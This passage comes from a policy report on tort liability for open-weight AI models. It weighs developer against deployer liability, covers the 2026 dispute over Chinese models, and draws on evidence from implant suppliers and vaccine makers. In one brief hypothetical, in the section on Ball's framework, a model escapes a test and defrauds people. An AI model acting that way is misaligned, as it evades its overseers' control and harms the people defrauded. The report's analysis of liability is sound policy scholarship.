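This exemption works only if downstream companies can find the faults in what they download. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, thinks they often can't, and calls it impractical to make commercial vendors carry the whole burden of inspection. The article concerns ordinary open-source software. It cites an industry audit of 1,067 codebases that found open-source code in 96% of them and high-risk vulnerabilities in 74%. Much of this code comes from projects that are abandoned or have a single volunteer maintainer, and each project may depend on hundreds of others.

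One example is XZ Utils, a compression tool included in almost all Linux systems. Its only maintainer was an unpaid volunteer. From 2021, people using false names won his trust and pressed him to hand over control, which he did in January 2023. A year later, one of them released an update containing a hidden back door. Another programmer happened to notice it before it spread widely. A company that had relied on the tool for years would have had little reason to suspect the new version.

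Choi compares free code with donated food and blood. The common law gives no special protection to someone who gives away tainted food with good intentions. Legislatures later created limited safe harbours for donors. The federal Good Samaritan law of 1996, for instance, protects people who donate apparently wholesome food to charities in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent. Choi would extend liability to open-source code, with similar safe harbours.

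A second article, *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026), applies the argument to AI models. Charities were once immune from negligence claims, and Choi argues that the supposed immunity of open-source AI rests on the same discredited idea. On this view, a release may be generous and useful to the public, but its developer should still have to take due care. It also shouldn't matter whether the model meets the definition of "open source", a test that EU product law applies.

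The comparison with donated food works well in one respect, because Meta and Google can afford to test the models they give away, whereas the volunteer behind XZ Utils could hardly have afforded a security team. It works badly in another, because food donors know that people will eat what they give, while the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses. This makes it harder to say what due care requires of the developer.

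In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues for ordinary negligence over stricter rules. Negligence covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury, while product liability usually requires a commercial sale or distribution and so may miss many open releases. Negligence also lets a court consider how the developer released the model. For example, a developer that fears its model might encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves can correct a closed model as problems appear, but has to test and correct an open-weight model before release.

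But a court can also weigh the benefits of openness. Ramakrishnan lists several, including less concentration of power among a few companies and safety research that requires direct access to the weights. Strict liability does not account for these benefits, because it makes developers pay for all the harm their models do while others receive much of the benefit. This problem seems especially serious when a developer gives the weights away. Suppose a free medical model brings clinics and patients benefits worth $10 million a year and causes $2 million of harm a year even when everybody takes reasonable care. Its developer earns $1 million a year from a hosting service. Under strict developer liability, the developer would lose $1 million a year by releasing the model, so it would withhold it, even though the benefits exceed the harm by $8 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would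 owe nothing and could release the model.

An English judge gave one traditional answer in 1880, that a dangerous machine ought to stop running if its profits can't pay for the damage it causes. Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability would also distort developers' choice of markets, because they might avoid consumers, some of whom have mental-health problems, and serve corporate customers instead.

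Under a negligence rule, the developer would be liable for only some harms. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer gives a university the weights of its newest model, and the university retrains them to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this carelessly and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, the university should be liable, and the developer should be liable only if it had reason to expect carelessness. Buytaert would presumably agree. Ng thinks base models should carry no liability. Ramakrishnan calls that view indefensible, but even he thinks courts may need to limit the developer's duty of care.

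He would make negligence easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when it clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child's suicide. This works best when one company controls the model from training to use. If a modifier, a host and a deployer have all changed the system since its release, the malfunction is evidence that somebody may have been careless, but it does not identify who.

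Ramakrishnan also sees a defect in tort law that no change to the liability rules would fully cure. A developer that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use against it. Liability may therefore discourage developers from studying the risks of their own models, even though the public depends heavily on them to investigate new risks. He concludes that models also need to be regulated before release, either by the government or by neutral experts with the power to check developers' work.

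### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball also favors outside checks but would use them partly to replace lawsuits. He thinks tort law can handle most harm from the use of AI in businesses and products. He also accepts that a developer should be liable if its own model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. But he objects to making developers pay when their customers misuse a model.

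His main argument compares AI with electricity and telephones. A power company may be liable if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses the electricity. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company for carrying the fraudster's call. Governments regulate these industries closely instead, since no company could pay for all the harm people do with such a basic technology. AI has an even wider range of uses, and a developer can foresee, at least in general terms, almost any harm an intelligent person might cause with it, so foreseeability does little to limit the developer's liability.

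Ball also argues that, for open weights, any liability for development would in practice become strict liability. A developer can always apply stronger safeguards to a closed model than to an open one, so a plaintiff could always point to some precaution that the open developer failed to take.

A possible reply, based on Ramakrishnan's account of negligence, is that the law requires reasonable precautions, not every possible one, and that keeping a model closed also has disadvantages. In the example of the free medical model, withholding the weights would prevent $2 million of harm but sacrifice $10 million of benefits, so a court that weighed both should not find the release negligent. Ball doubts that judges and juries would be so predictable. Too few cases have involved open weights to show who is right, and a developer deciding whether to release a model may care as much about the uncertainty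 as about the likely verdict.

Ball also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm that deployed Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to pursue, whether or not it was at fault. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's figures, victims receive about half of the money awarded in US tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. In his earlier essay *How Should AI Liability Work?*, he blames the expansion of US liability in the twentieth century for insurance shortages and for vaccine makers leaving the market.

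Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to have one of these bodies certify them and audit them every year. In return, they would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, much as a food donor can lose its own legal protection.

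The protection might do little for the developer in the case of the patient with chest pain. The patient asked a medical chatbot a medical question, which is not misuse. The developer could argue that the chatbot firm misused the model by using it with patients, but not if the developer had suggested triage as a use. Certification could also be difficult for open-weight models, because the safeguards Ball wants to encourage include monitoring how people use a model, and he admits that developers of open-weight models often can't do this. He suggests that such models could have their own standards. In 2025 he also thought that the benefits of the best open models probably outweighed their extra risks, though he said this could change.

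*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, centers on the fear that closed companies' habits will become the standard for everyone. Several US states had by then tried to define or expand developers' liability for misuse and modification by others, and many of their proposals exempted cheaper or smaller models. The essay describes the result as a cliff, because the developer of an open model that grows past the threshold faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply. A closed developer can at least restrict access and document what it did, while an open developer has to answer for how strangers use and modify its model. By August 2025 people had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

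The essay proposes allowing open release by default and restricting a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost. Other parties can often do so. Deployers can filter prompts, banks can block suspicious payments, and sellers of dangerous materials can check their buyers. If necessary, the government could also require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with public safety institutes and record their reasons for going ahead.

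The essay relied on the claim that even the best models gave criminals only negligible help, which is now harder to defend. By 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, models had arguably surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. This strengthens the case for testing models before release, which AI Frontiers was already willing to accept. It doesn't show that damages would work better than testing, especially if the criminals who misuse a model are hard to find and its developer is hard to sue.

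### The dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026 these disagreements became part of a public fight over Chinese models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban leading Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Moonshot of theft by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Just Security reported that Moonshot denied it. By 24 July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration was defending open weights in general while still accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic.

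The same day, technology companies published a letter defending open weights. The early copy hosted by NVIDIA, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed days later, after their absence had drawn attention. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235. The signatories concede that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections that respond to demonstrated harm.

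Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that openness helps people develop safeguards, and its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years. Masnick was unpersuaded and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

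Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply mentions liability, so they don't show which of the three positions the companies hold. The signatories would probably disagree if they had to choose one. Microsoft's later copy of the letter lists developers such as Meta and Mistral, hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, and companies such as Uber and DoorDash that are more likely to be deployers. A ban on open weights would hurt all of them, but a rule that made only deployers liable would protect the developers at the expense of the other signatories. Amodei calls for testing similar to what Ball and the AI Frontiers essay would accept, but he would make it compulsory and offers no protection from lawsuits in return.

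The US government has so far neither banned open-weight models nor required testing of them. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the administration's voluntary review of new models would exempt American open-weight ones. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the review framework also bars any interpretation that would restrict open models after release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that by mid-October the US had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. That could leave lawsuits, mostly under state law, as one of the main legal checks on an American open-weight release.

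Developer liability would be a weak check on Chinese developers. A patient in Ohio could sue Meta or Google much more easily than Moonshot, and would have a better chance of collecting damages. Developer liability would therefore burden American companies that release weights the most, while anyone injured by a product built on a Chinese model might still have only the deployer to sue. Supporters of developer liability have to explain why this would not push open development abroad. Supporters of deployer liability can say that their rule treats American and Chinese models alike, at least when the deployer is American.

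### Five questions that divide the positions

Some of this disagreement is about fairness, and evidence won't settle it. Much of the rest comes down to five questions about what people would do under each rule:

1. **Do suppliers withdraw?** Ball and the AI Frontiers essay expect uncertain liability to discourage developers from releasing capable models. Choi and Ramakrishnan think that developers can live with a duty of care if courts or legislatures set sensible limits to it. Makers of implant materials and vaccines have faced a similar choice.

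2. **Do users adopt less?** Kretschmer and colleagues and Buytaert want deployers to take more care with open models. Deployers might instead stop using them, or stop offering the product at all.

3. **Does use concentrate in fewer firms?** Kretschmer and colleagues fear that heavy liability for developers would favour the largest ones. Liability for deployers could do the same one step further down the chain, by favouring firms with lawyers and insurance, or closed vendors that promise to cover their customers' losses.

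4. **Can deployers prevent the harm and pay for it?** Buytaert points to permissions and human approval, which deployers control. Choi doubts that they can inspect everything they build on. A small firm may also have too little money to compensate anyone, which is why some economists would add backup liability for the developer.

5. **What follows for safety?** Fewer open releases would leave criminals with fewer models to misuse, and independent researchers with fewer to study. Liability may make companies more careful or, as Ramakrishnan warns, less willing to look for problems.

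## Does liability make suppliers withdraw? Evidence from implants and vaccines

General-purpose models, like plastics, have thousands of uses, a few of which can injure people. In the early 1990s, many American makers of plastics and silicone stopped supplying materials for medical implants because they feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured how this affected the companies that depended on them.

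### DuPont and the jaw implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of implants for the jaw joint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons quickly adopted it. Several years later they began to find the implants breaking up and nearby bone wasting away. In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more. Vitek filed for bankruptcy that June.

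Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the Teflon in the implants. According to Galasso and Luo's 2019 working paper, an earlier version of the same study, each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont earned a few thousand dollars in total. Patients in more than 40 states filed 651 lawsuits against it. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it over $40 million, or more than $60,000 per lawsuit. The House Judiciary Committee's 1998 report on biomaterials gives lower figures, less than $100 of Teflon and several million dollars in legal costs, but there too the legal costs far exceeded the value of the Teflon.

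DuPont told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that the makers must rely on their own medical judgment, and it often cited research on adverse reactions. It could also invoke the component-parts doctrine, which limits the liability of companies that supply only an ingredient. DuPont won in court with these defences, but it still had to pay to present them. In January 1993 it told customers that it would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped such sales in 1992, amid lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

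In an industry survey that Galasso and Luo cite, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them. Implants brought in only 0.005% of what the suppliers' polymers earned in other industries, so they had little reason to take the risk.

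### The effect on other implants

Galasso and Luo measured the damage using difference-in-differences on 46,645 US medical device patents applied for from 1985 to 1995. They sorted the patents into about 2,700 narrow technical categories and treated a category as affected if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the safety failures had occurred. The comparison shows whether patenting by companies that made other implants, such as hip joints, fell after 1990 relative to patenting by companies that made other devices.

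After 1990, implant categories had about 36% fewer patents a year than would have been expected without the lawsuits. The average non-implant category had 2.06 patents a year in that period, and implant categories had previously averaged 0.52 fewer, so the expected figure was about 1.54. The actual figure was 0.56 lower. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. The shortfall began that year and was about four times as large by 1995, as more suppliers withdrew.

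Patenting might also have fallen because patients became afraid of implants or because implant makers feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo therefore compared US firms with foreign ones. Foreign firms that sold implants in the US faced the same patients and courts, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the country. Their implant patenting fell by only 0.11 patents per category a year, and that of US firms fell by 0.34 more. Hospital records also show no significant drop in implant operations. The loss of suppliers was probably an important cause, though Galasso and Luo do not claim it was the only one.

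The effect reached firms of every size, but it was smallest for the six largest, which could offer suppliers better indemnities and insurance. It also spread well beyond the products that had failed. By contrast, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits against device makers were associated with fewer new products in the categories concerned, but found no spillover to other categories. A shared supplier can spread the effect of one bad product to many good ones, and so could an AI developer whose model underlies hundreds of products.

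The suppliers themselves kept inventing. Patents on the affected polymers did not fall significantly, even at DuPont. Liability might likewise lead AI developers to stop publishing weights without slowing their research. The loss would fall on the firms that build on open models, and a study that counted only new models would not measure it.

This evidence does not prove that the lawsuits did more harm than good. Galasso and Luo value the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they do not fully subtract the injuries those devices might have caused, and they warn against reading too much into the estimate. Vitek's implant also seemed promising when it was new, and it went on to injure patients.

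### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

In August 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring suppliers back. Under the Act, a company that supplies raw materials or components for implants can be liable only if it made the implant, sold it, or if what it supplied failed to meet the agreed or published specifications. The Act does not cover claims over silicone gel in breast implants.

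A supplier can ask the court to dismiss the case at the start, and the patient can demand very little evidence from the supplier until the court decides. If a later trial against the implant maker suggests that the supplier's negligence caused the injury, the court can bring the supplier back into the case. The House Judiciary Committee had found no case in which a final judgment held a biomaterials supplier liable, so the Act mainly made it cheaper for suppliers to win cases they would have won anyway. Suppliers had invoked the Act five times by 2016 and succeeded every time, according to an industry article that Galasso and Luo cite.

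Implant patenting by US firms began to recover soon after the Act and returned to its earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this analysis illustrative. Implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities, which may explain part of the recovery. Patenting never rose above its earlier relative level to make up for the decline, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

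Some members of the House committee opposed the bill because they saw no evidence of a shortage. The 1997 register of medical devices listed several makers of almost every implant that was said to be running out. These members also argued that the threat of lawsuits gave suppliers a reason to inspect and test their materials.

Their evidence on shortages is compatible with Galasso and Luo's. Implant makers had stockpiled materials and kept them for existing products. The president of one company asked Congress how it could set supplies aside for research "when the surgeon needs our products to save a life today". Patients could still get existing implants, but companies developed fewer new ones. Liability for open-weight developers would probably have a similar effect, with existing models still available but fewer new ones developed.

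The episode also complicates the case for deployer liability. US law already had something close to it for implants, because the implant maker was responsible and the supplier usually was not. Suppliers left anyway, because patients had reason to sue someone else when an implant maker went bankrupt. Making deployers liable may therefore do little to reassure developers unless the law also gives developers a quick way out of lawsuits.

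### A supplier's decision in numbers

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why suppliers left. A supplier sells one material to a small, risky market, such as implants, and to a large, safe one. In the risky market, buyers' valuations of the material, after their own development costs, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at price *p* a share 1 − *p* of them buy it. The material costs nothing to make, but each unit sold brings an expected legal cost of *l*, which can include damages, lawyers' fees and the burden of uncertainty.

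The supplier's profit in the risky market is (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*). Profit is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2, halfway between the legal cost and the most any buyer would pay.

| Expected legal cost per unit | Price | Share of buyers who purchase | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Above 1 | None that pays | 0 | 0 (supplier leaves) |

When the legal cost rises from 0 to 0.5, the supplier passes half of it on through the price. Sales halve, and profit falls by three-quarters. If the cost exceeds 1, no buyer would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier leaves the market.

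A large supplier loses very little by leaving a risky market. Suppose the safe market is 99 times the size of the risky one. The supplier earns 24.75 in the safe market and 0.25 in the risky one, so leaving costs it 1% of its profit, but its former customers lose their whole supply. This explains why DuPont's research could continue while implant research suffered.

In this simple setting, the outcome would be the same whether the law made the supplier or the buyer liable. If buyers had to bear the legal cost of 0.5, they would pay less for the material, so the supplier would lower its price to 0.25. Buyers' total cost would be 0.75, and a quarter of them would still buy. Galasso and Luo note that this no longer holds when buyers may go bankrupt or when contracts are hard to write, as they were for implants.

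### When the product is free

Open weights differ from polymers in two ways that Galasso and Luo's model leaves out. The adaptation below is this report's own.

A developer that gives its model away can't raise the price to cover legal costs, so indirect benefits have to make the release worthwhile. Suppose the developer gains 0.1 whenever a firm adopts its model, perhaps because some adopters later pay for hosting. If the developer bears an expected legal cost of 0.5 per adoption, it loses 0.4 each time and will not release the model. If deployers bear the cost instead, the half who value the model at more than 0.5 will still adopt it, and the developer will still gain from the release.

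| Who bears a legal cost of 0.5 | Share of firms that use a material sold at a price | Share of firms that use free weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (there is no such cost) | 50% | 100% |
| Supplier or developer | 25% | 0% |
| Buyer or deployer | 25% | 50% |

Who was liable made no difference to the use of the material, but it determines whether anyone can use free weights. If the legal cost matches the real harm, deployer liability stops uses that are worth less than the harm they cause and lets the others continue. This assumes that deployers can pay for the harm they cause, which many small firms cannot.

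Published weights also reach every market at once. DuPont could stop selling to implant makers and keep its other customers, but a developer that publishes weights can't withhold them from clinics alone. Suppose a model has ten uses, each worth $100,000 a year to the developer in indirect benefits. Nine carry no legal risk, and one, medical advice, carries an expected legal cost of $1.5 million a year. A supplier that could choose its customers would drop medical advice and keep $900,000 a year. An open-weight developer would lose $500,000 a year by releasing the model, so the legal risk from one use would keep the model out of all ten markets.

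Developers have some ways to separate the markets. A licence could forbid medical use, but DuPont had told implant makers that its materials were not for medical use, and patients sued it anyway. A developer could also try to remove medical knowledge from the training data, though this would make the model somewhat less useful for other purposes. The simplest solution would be to keep the model closed and choose who can use it, which is closest to what DuPont did.

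A negligence rule would make withdrawal less common, because it spares careful developers from damages. But DuPont also owed no damages in the cases that went to trial. The cost of defending lawsuits may be enough to deter a developer that earns little from a release.

### What developers gain from releasing weights

Because developers rely on indirect benefits to justify a release, those with the least to gain should be the most sensitive to liability. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) distinguishes strategic benefits to reputation and market position from legal benefits in areas such as the EU AI Act, US copyright law and privacy. If a developer publishes weights partly to qualify for a legal exemption, a new liability could cancel out that advantage.

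The benefits of release also differ in how much they depend on use. A company that sells hosting needs other firms to build on its weights, while one that wants to impress researchers and recruits gets much of that benefit by the day of release. Nvidia has another reason to release open models, since it sells the chips people need to run them.

Meta and Google most resemble DuPont. They have a great deal of money for plaintiffs to pursue and earn most of it from other businesses, so they could stop releasing weights without losing much. Moonshot and Mistral are more like makers of a single product. They would lose more by abandoning open weights, but they also have less money to attract a lawsuit.

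Non-profit developers are a harder case, because the benefits of their releases go mostly to other people. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, thinks open developers should meet the same legal standards as closed ones, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. He also finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones. If he is right, the loss from fewer releases would be smaller than defenders of open models fear.

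### Childhood vaccines and the 1986 compensation scheme

Vaccine makers faced a different choice from DuPont's because the lawsuits were over their own product. In the 1980s many parents blamed the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, for injuries to their children. Lawsuits against its three US makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984 (Kim, Demir and colleagues, *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*, 2023). The damages claimed in 1984 totaled $1.3 billion, according to an analysis quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). That was more than 20 times the year's sales at the market price of $2.80 a dose. Insurers had to allow for the possibility of awards that large, even though courts rarely grant everything plaintiffs claim.

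Two of the three makers of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccine stopped distributing it in 1984. Wyeth blamed its exposure to liability, the cost of litigation and the difficulty of finding affordable insurance. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) records that Connaught could not get insurance at an acceptable price. Some batches from Lederle, the remaining maker, then failed the company's own quality requirements. In *Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Shortage*, the CDC, the US public health agency, warned that some areas might run out from January 1985. Health officials asked doctors to postpone the doses that children usually received at 18 months and at 4 to 6 years.

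Connaught resumed distribution as soon as it obtained insurance, before Congress changed the law. The company apparently found liability tolerable once it could insure against it. Open-weight developers may be harder to insure than vaccine makers, because an insurer can count doses but can't easily count copies of a model or find out how people use them.

By 1986 the US had one maker of polio vaccine, one of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and two of DTP. Lawsuits contributed to this, as did rising production costs and the small size of the vaccine market compared with the drug market. That year Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which took full effect in 1988. It let families claim compensation from a federal programme without showing that the maker was at fault. Makers gained immunity for unavoidable injuries but could still be liable for negligence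 or wilful misconduct. A tax on each dose, initially $4.56 for DTP and $0.29 for oral polio vaccine, paid for the programme.

Lederle later cut its list price for DTP from $11.40 a dose to $5.41, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. Even with the tax, the vaccine cost 13% less than in 1986. The company credited the decline in lawsuits and the compensation scheme.

Kim and colleagues used data from 1980 to 1995 to compare four types of vaccine covered by the 1986 Act with types it did not cover. Output of the covered types rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to the others, but the increase was statistically significant only from the third year. They found no clear effect on prices or on clinical trials of new vaccines. When Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, began to pay for certain vaccines, output rose by as much as 20 million doses a year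 and manufacturers ran about three more trials.

These estimates are fragile because only four vaccine types were covered. They suggest that protection from lawsuits helped keep existing vaccines on the market, while paying customers did more to encourage new ones. Similarly, whether firms are willing to build on an open-weight model may matter more to its developer than legal protection.

The vaccine scheme also let injured people claim from a fund instead of suing the manufacturer. The biomaterials law removed the supplier as a defendant without creating a fund, which left patients to pursue the implant maker even if it was insolvent. Congress could not copy the vaccine tax directly for open models, because a free download has no sale to tax. It would have to charge hosts or deployers instead.

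### Did liability keep Meta's models out of Europe?

There is much less evidence from AI itself. The best-known case of a developer withholding weights for legal reasons is Meta's Llama 3.2, released in September 2024. Its licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the models that process images. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation.

Product liability probably doesn't explain why Meta restricted these models in the EU. Meta let Europeans download the text-only models in the same family, although a patient could also sue over bad advice from those. The licence also allowed people in the EU to use finished products that contained the restricted models. If Meta had mainly feared claims from injured Europeans, it would have had good reason to forbid that. Data protection is a better explanation, since a few months earlier Meta had paused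 plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish data protection regulator intervened.

The case shows that a large developer will exclude a whole region when it dislikes the law there, and that it can do so by licence while still releasing the model elsewhere. But regulation and liability work differently. A regulator can fine a developer that breaks the rules even if nobody is injured, and compliance usually depends on what the developer did before release. Liability depends on later injuries, which may happen in products the developer has never heard of, so an exclusion clause might satisfy a regulator without preventing a lawsuit.

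The indemnity in Google's terms for its medical models is closer to a response to liability, and Google still published those models. Their publication is only weak evidence that liability would not cause mass withdrawal, because courts have rarely tested developers' liability so far and Google may expect to win.

### Would open release move abroad?

Developer liability can deter only developers who expect to pay damages. If American companies stopped releasing weights, developers in China or elsewhere might take their place.

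The implant case offers partial support. Implant patenting fell much less among foreign firms than among American ones, and Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in British, French and German patents granted to non-US applicants. Suppliers without large assets or sales in the US felt safer selling to implant makers abroad. But American manufacturers could not rely on foreign suppliers, because any company that sold to American customers risked an American lawsuit. Congress found that some foreign suppliers refused to sell materials for certain devices made in the US, and in 1985 the National Research Council thought that foreign vaccine makers were unlikely to enter the American market because of liability.

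Open weights could cross this barrier much more easily, because an American court might have no jurisdiction over a foreign company that only posted files online. American firms would also lose little performance by switching to Chinese models, since by Raschka's measure Moonshot's best model is ahead of the best American open-weight one. With strict developer liability in the US, more American products would therefore probably run on Chinese models, unless the government banned them or customers refused them.

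American developers could not escape liability simply by moving abroad, because courts could still reach the US assets and revenue of Meta or Google wherever they trained their models. Some Chinese developers are exposed as well. Alibaba does business in the US, and its shares trade in New York. A patient with a judgment against Moonshot might try to collect any fees that large American hosts owed the company under its licence. Chinese developers' exposure will grow as they earn more from American customers.

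Developer liability could make American weights both scarcer and more attractive to deployers. Where the law holds developers and deployers jointly liable, a chatbot firm that builds on an American model has a wealthy co-defendant to share the damages, while one that builds on a Chinese model may have to pay them all. American models would lose this advantage if developers could use their licences to pass the cost back to deployers, as Google already tries to do in the terms for its medical models.

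## Does liability on users reduce adoption or steer it to safer products?

Under deployer liability, developers might keep publishing weights, but fewer firms might use them. A clinic that has to pay for a chatbot's mistakes could stop using chatbots, or it could look for one that makes fewer mistakes, which would raise demand for safer models. Economists have studied this choice most closely among doctors. Like deployers, doctors choose tools that companies make, and patients can sue them when treatment goes wrong.

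### A doctor's choice of device

Liability can make doctors afraid of new devices, as critics of US injury law often warn, but Galasso and Luo (2017) point out in *Tort Reform and Innovation* that it can also make doctors want new devices that reduce the risk of a lawsuit. An obstetrician who fears a claim might buy an instrument that frees a baby's head during a difficult caesarean, even if few patients ever need it.

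In Galasso and Luo's model, every device has a benefit to the patient, *b*, and a risk of a bad outcome, *r*, both between 0 and 1. *H* is the legal burden the doctor expects after a bad outcome. Insurance usually pays the damages, but *H* also includes lost time, stress and harm to the doctor's reputation. One study they cite found that the average doctor spends more than four years of a forty-year career with an unresolved malpractice claim.

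A device is worth *b* − *rH* to the doctor. Suppose the doctor can keep an existing device or switch to one of two new ones (the figures are invented):

| Device | Benefit | Risk | Worth when legal costs are low (*H* = 0.1) | Worth when legal costs are high (*H* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| New and safer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| New and riskier | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

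When legal costs are low, the doctor switches to the riskier new device, which helps patients most when it works. High legal costs lead the doctor to switch to the safer new device instead, so in this example liability changes which device the doctor adopts but does not stop adoption.

In general, the doctor adopts a new device if its benefit is at least *b*₀ − *H*(*r*₀ − *r*₁), where *b*₀ and *r*₀ describe the existing device and *r*₁ is the new one's risk. The doctor will therefore give up some benefit for a safer device, and will give up more as *H* rises. Galasso and Luo assume that ideas for new devices fall evenly across all combinations of benefit and risk. The share worth adopting is then 1 − *b*₀ + *H*(*r*₀ − ½), so higher liability increases adoption only if the existing device has a risk above one half. If the existing device has a benefit of 0.6, the shares are:

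| Risk of the existing device | New devices adopted, low legal costs | New devices adopted, high legal costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 52% |

The cut-off of one half depends on the assumption about ideas, but more generally, the effect of liability depends on what people would use otherwise. A clinic where experienced nurses answer patients' questions has a fairly safe alternative to a chatbot, so liability would probably make it less willing to try one. A clinic that already runs an untested open-weight model has more to gain from replacing it, so the same rule could encourage the clinic to upgrade.

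### What happened when states limited doctors' liability

To find out which effect was stronger in practice, Galasso and Luo studied state laws that cap non-economic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain and suffering. Twenty-five states introduced or removed such caps between 1985 and 2005, some of them more than once. Galasso and Luo counted the medical device patents that inventors in each state applied for each year, and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of the caps.

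Device patenting was about 14% lower when a cap was in place. A typical state without a cap had 28 such patents a year, so this amounts to about four fewer. The drop became noticeable only after five or six years, as one would expect if inventors respond slowly to what doctors want. When Texas and Ohio removed their caps, patenting rose relative to similar states. Caps had no significant effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so a general decline in invention is less likely to explain the result.

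Reducing doctors' liability led to less invention, which suggests that much of the demand for new devices came from doctors who wanted to avoid lawsuits. If liability had mainly discouraged doctors from using new devices, reducing it should have led to more invention.

The pattern across medical fields supports this explanation. Patents fell by about 17% in both surgery and orthopaedics, where a doctor's yearly chance of facing a claim is around 20%. Galasso and Luo found no significant change in dentistry and optics, where the chance is below 3%. If AI is similar, deployer liability would create the most demand for safer models in uses such as triage, where people are likely to sue, and very little in uses such as booking appointments.

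Caps also had little effect on the best and worst inventions, judged by how often later patents cited them. Doctors presumably want a much better device and reject a useless one regardless of liability. The losses were among inventions between these extremes, and were largest for patents in the second-highest fifth. Deployer liability might likewise matter most for models that are slightly less capable than their rivals but noticeably safer.

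The decline in device patents came almost entirely from inventors in the states that adopted caps, even though device companies sell across the country. Galasso and Luo attribute this to doctors, who invent many devices themselves. From 1990 to 1996, practising doctors helped invent 19% of the device patents in their data. Caps clearly reduced these patents, while the effect on other patents was half as large and not statistically significant. Open weights give deployers a similar opportunity, because a hospital that worries about lawsuits can retrain the model itself. With a closed model, it would depend much more on the vendor.

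Galasso and Luo infer what doctors wanted from what inventors patented, but patents are only a rough proxy for adoption. A surgeon may switch to a safer device already on sale without prompting a new patent, and many patented devices never reach a hospital. Galasso and Luo found no clear effect on applications to sell high-risk devices, though they warn that companies often delay these applications for strategic reasons.

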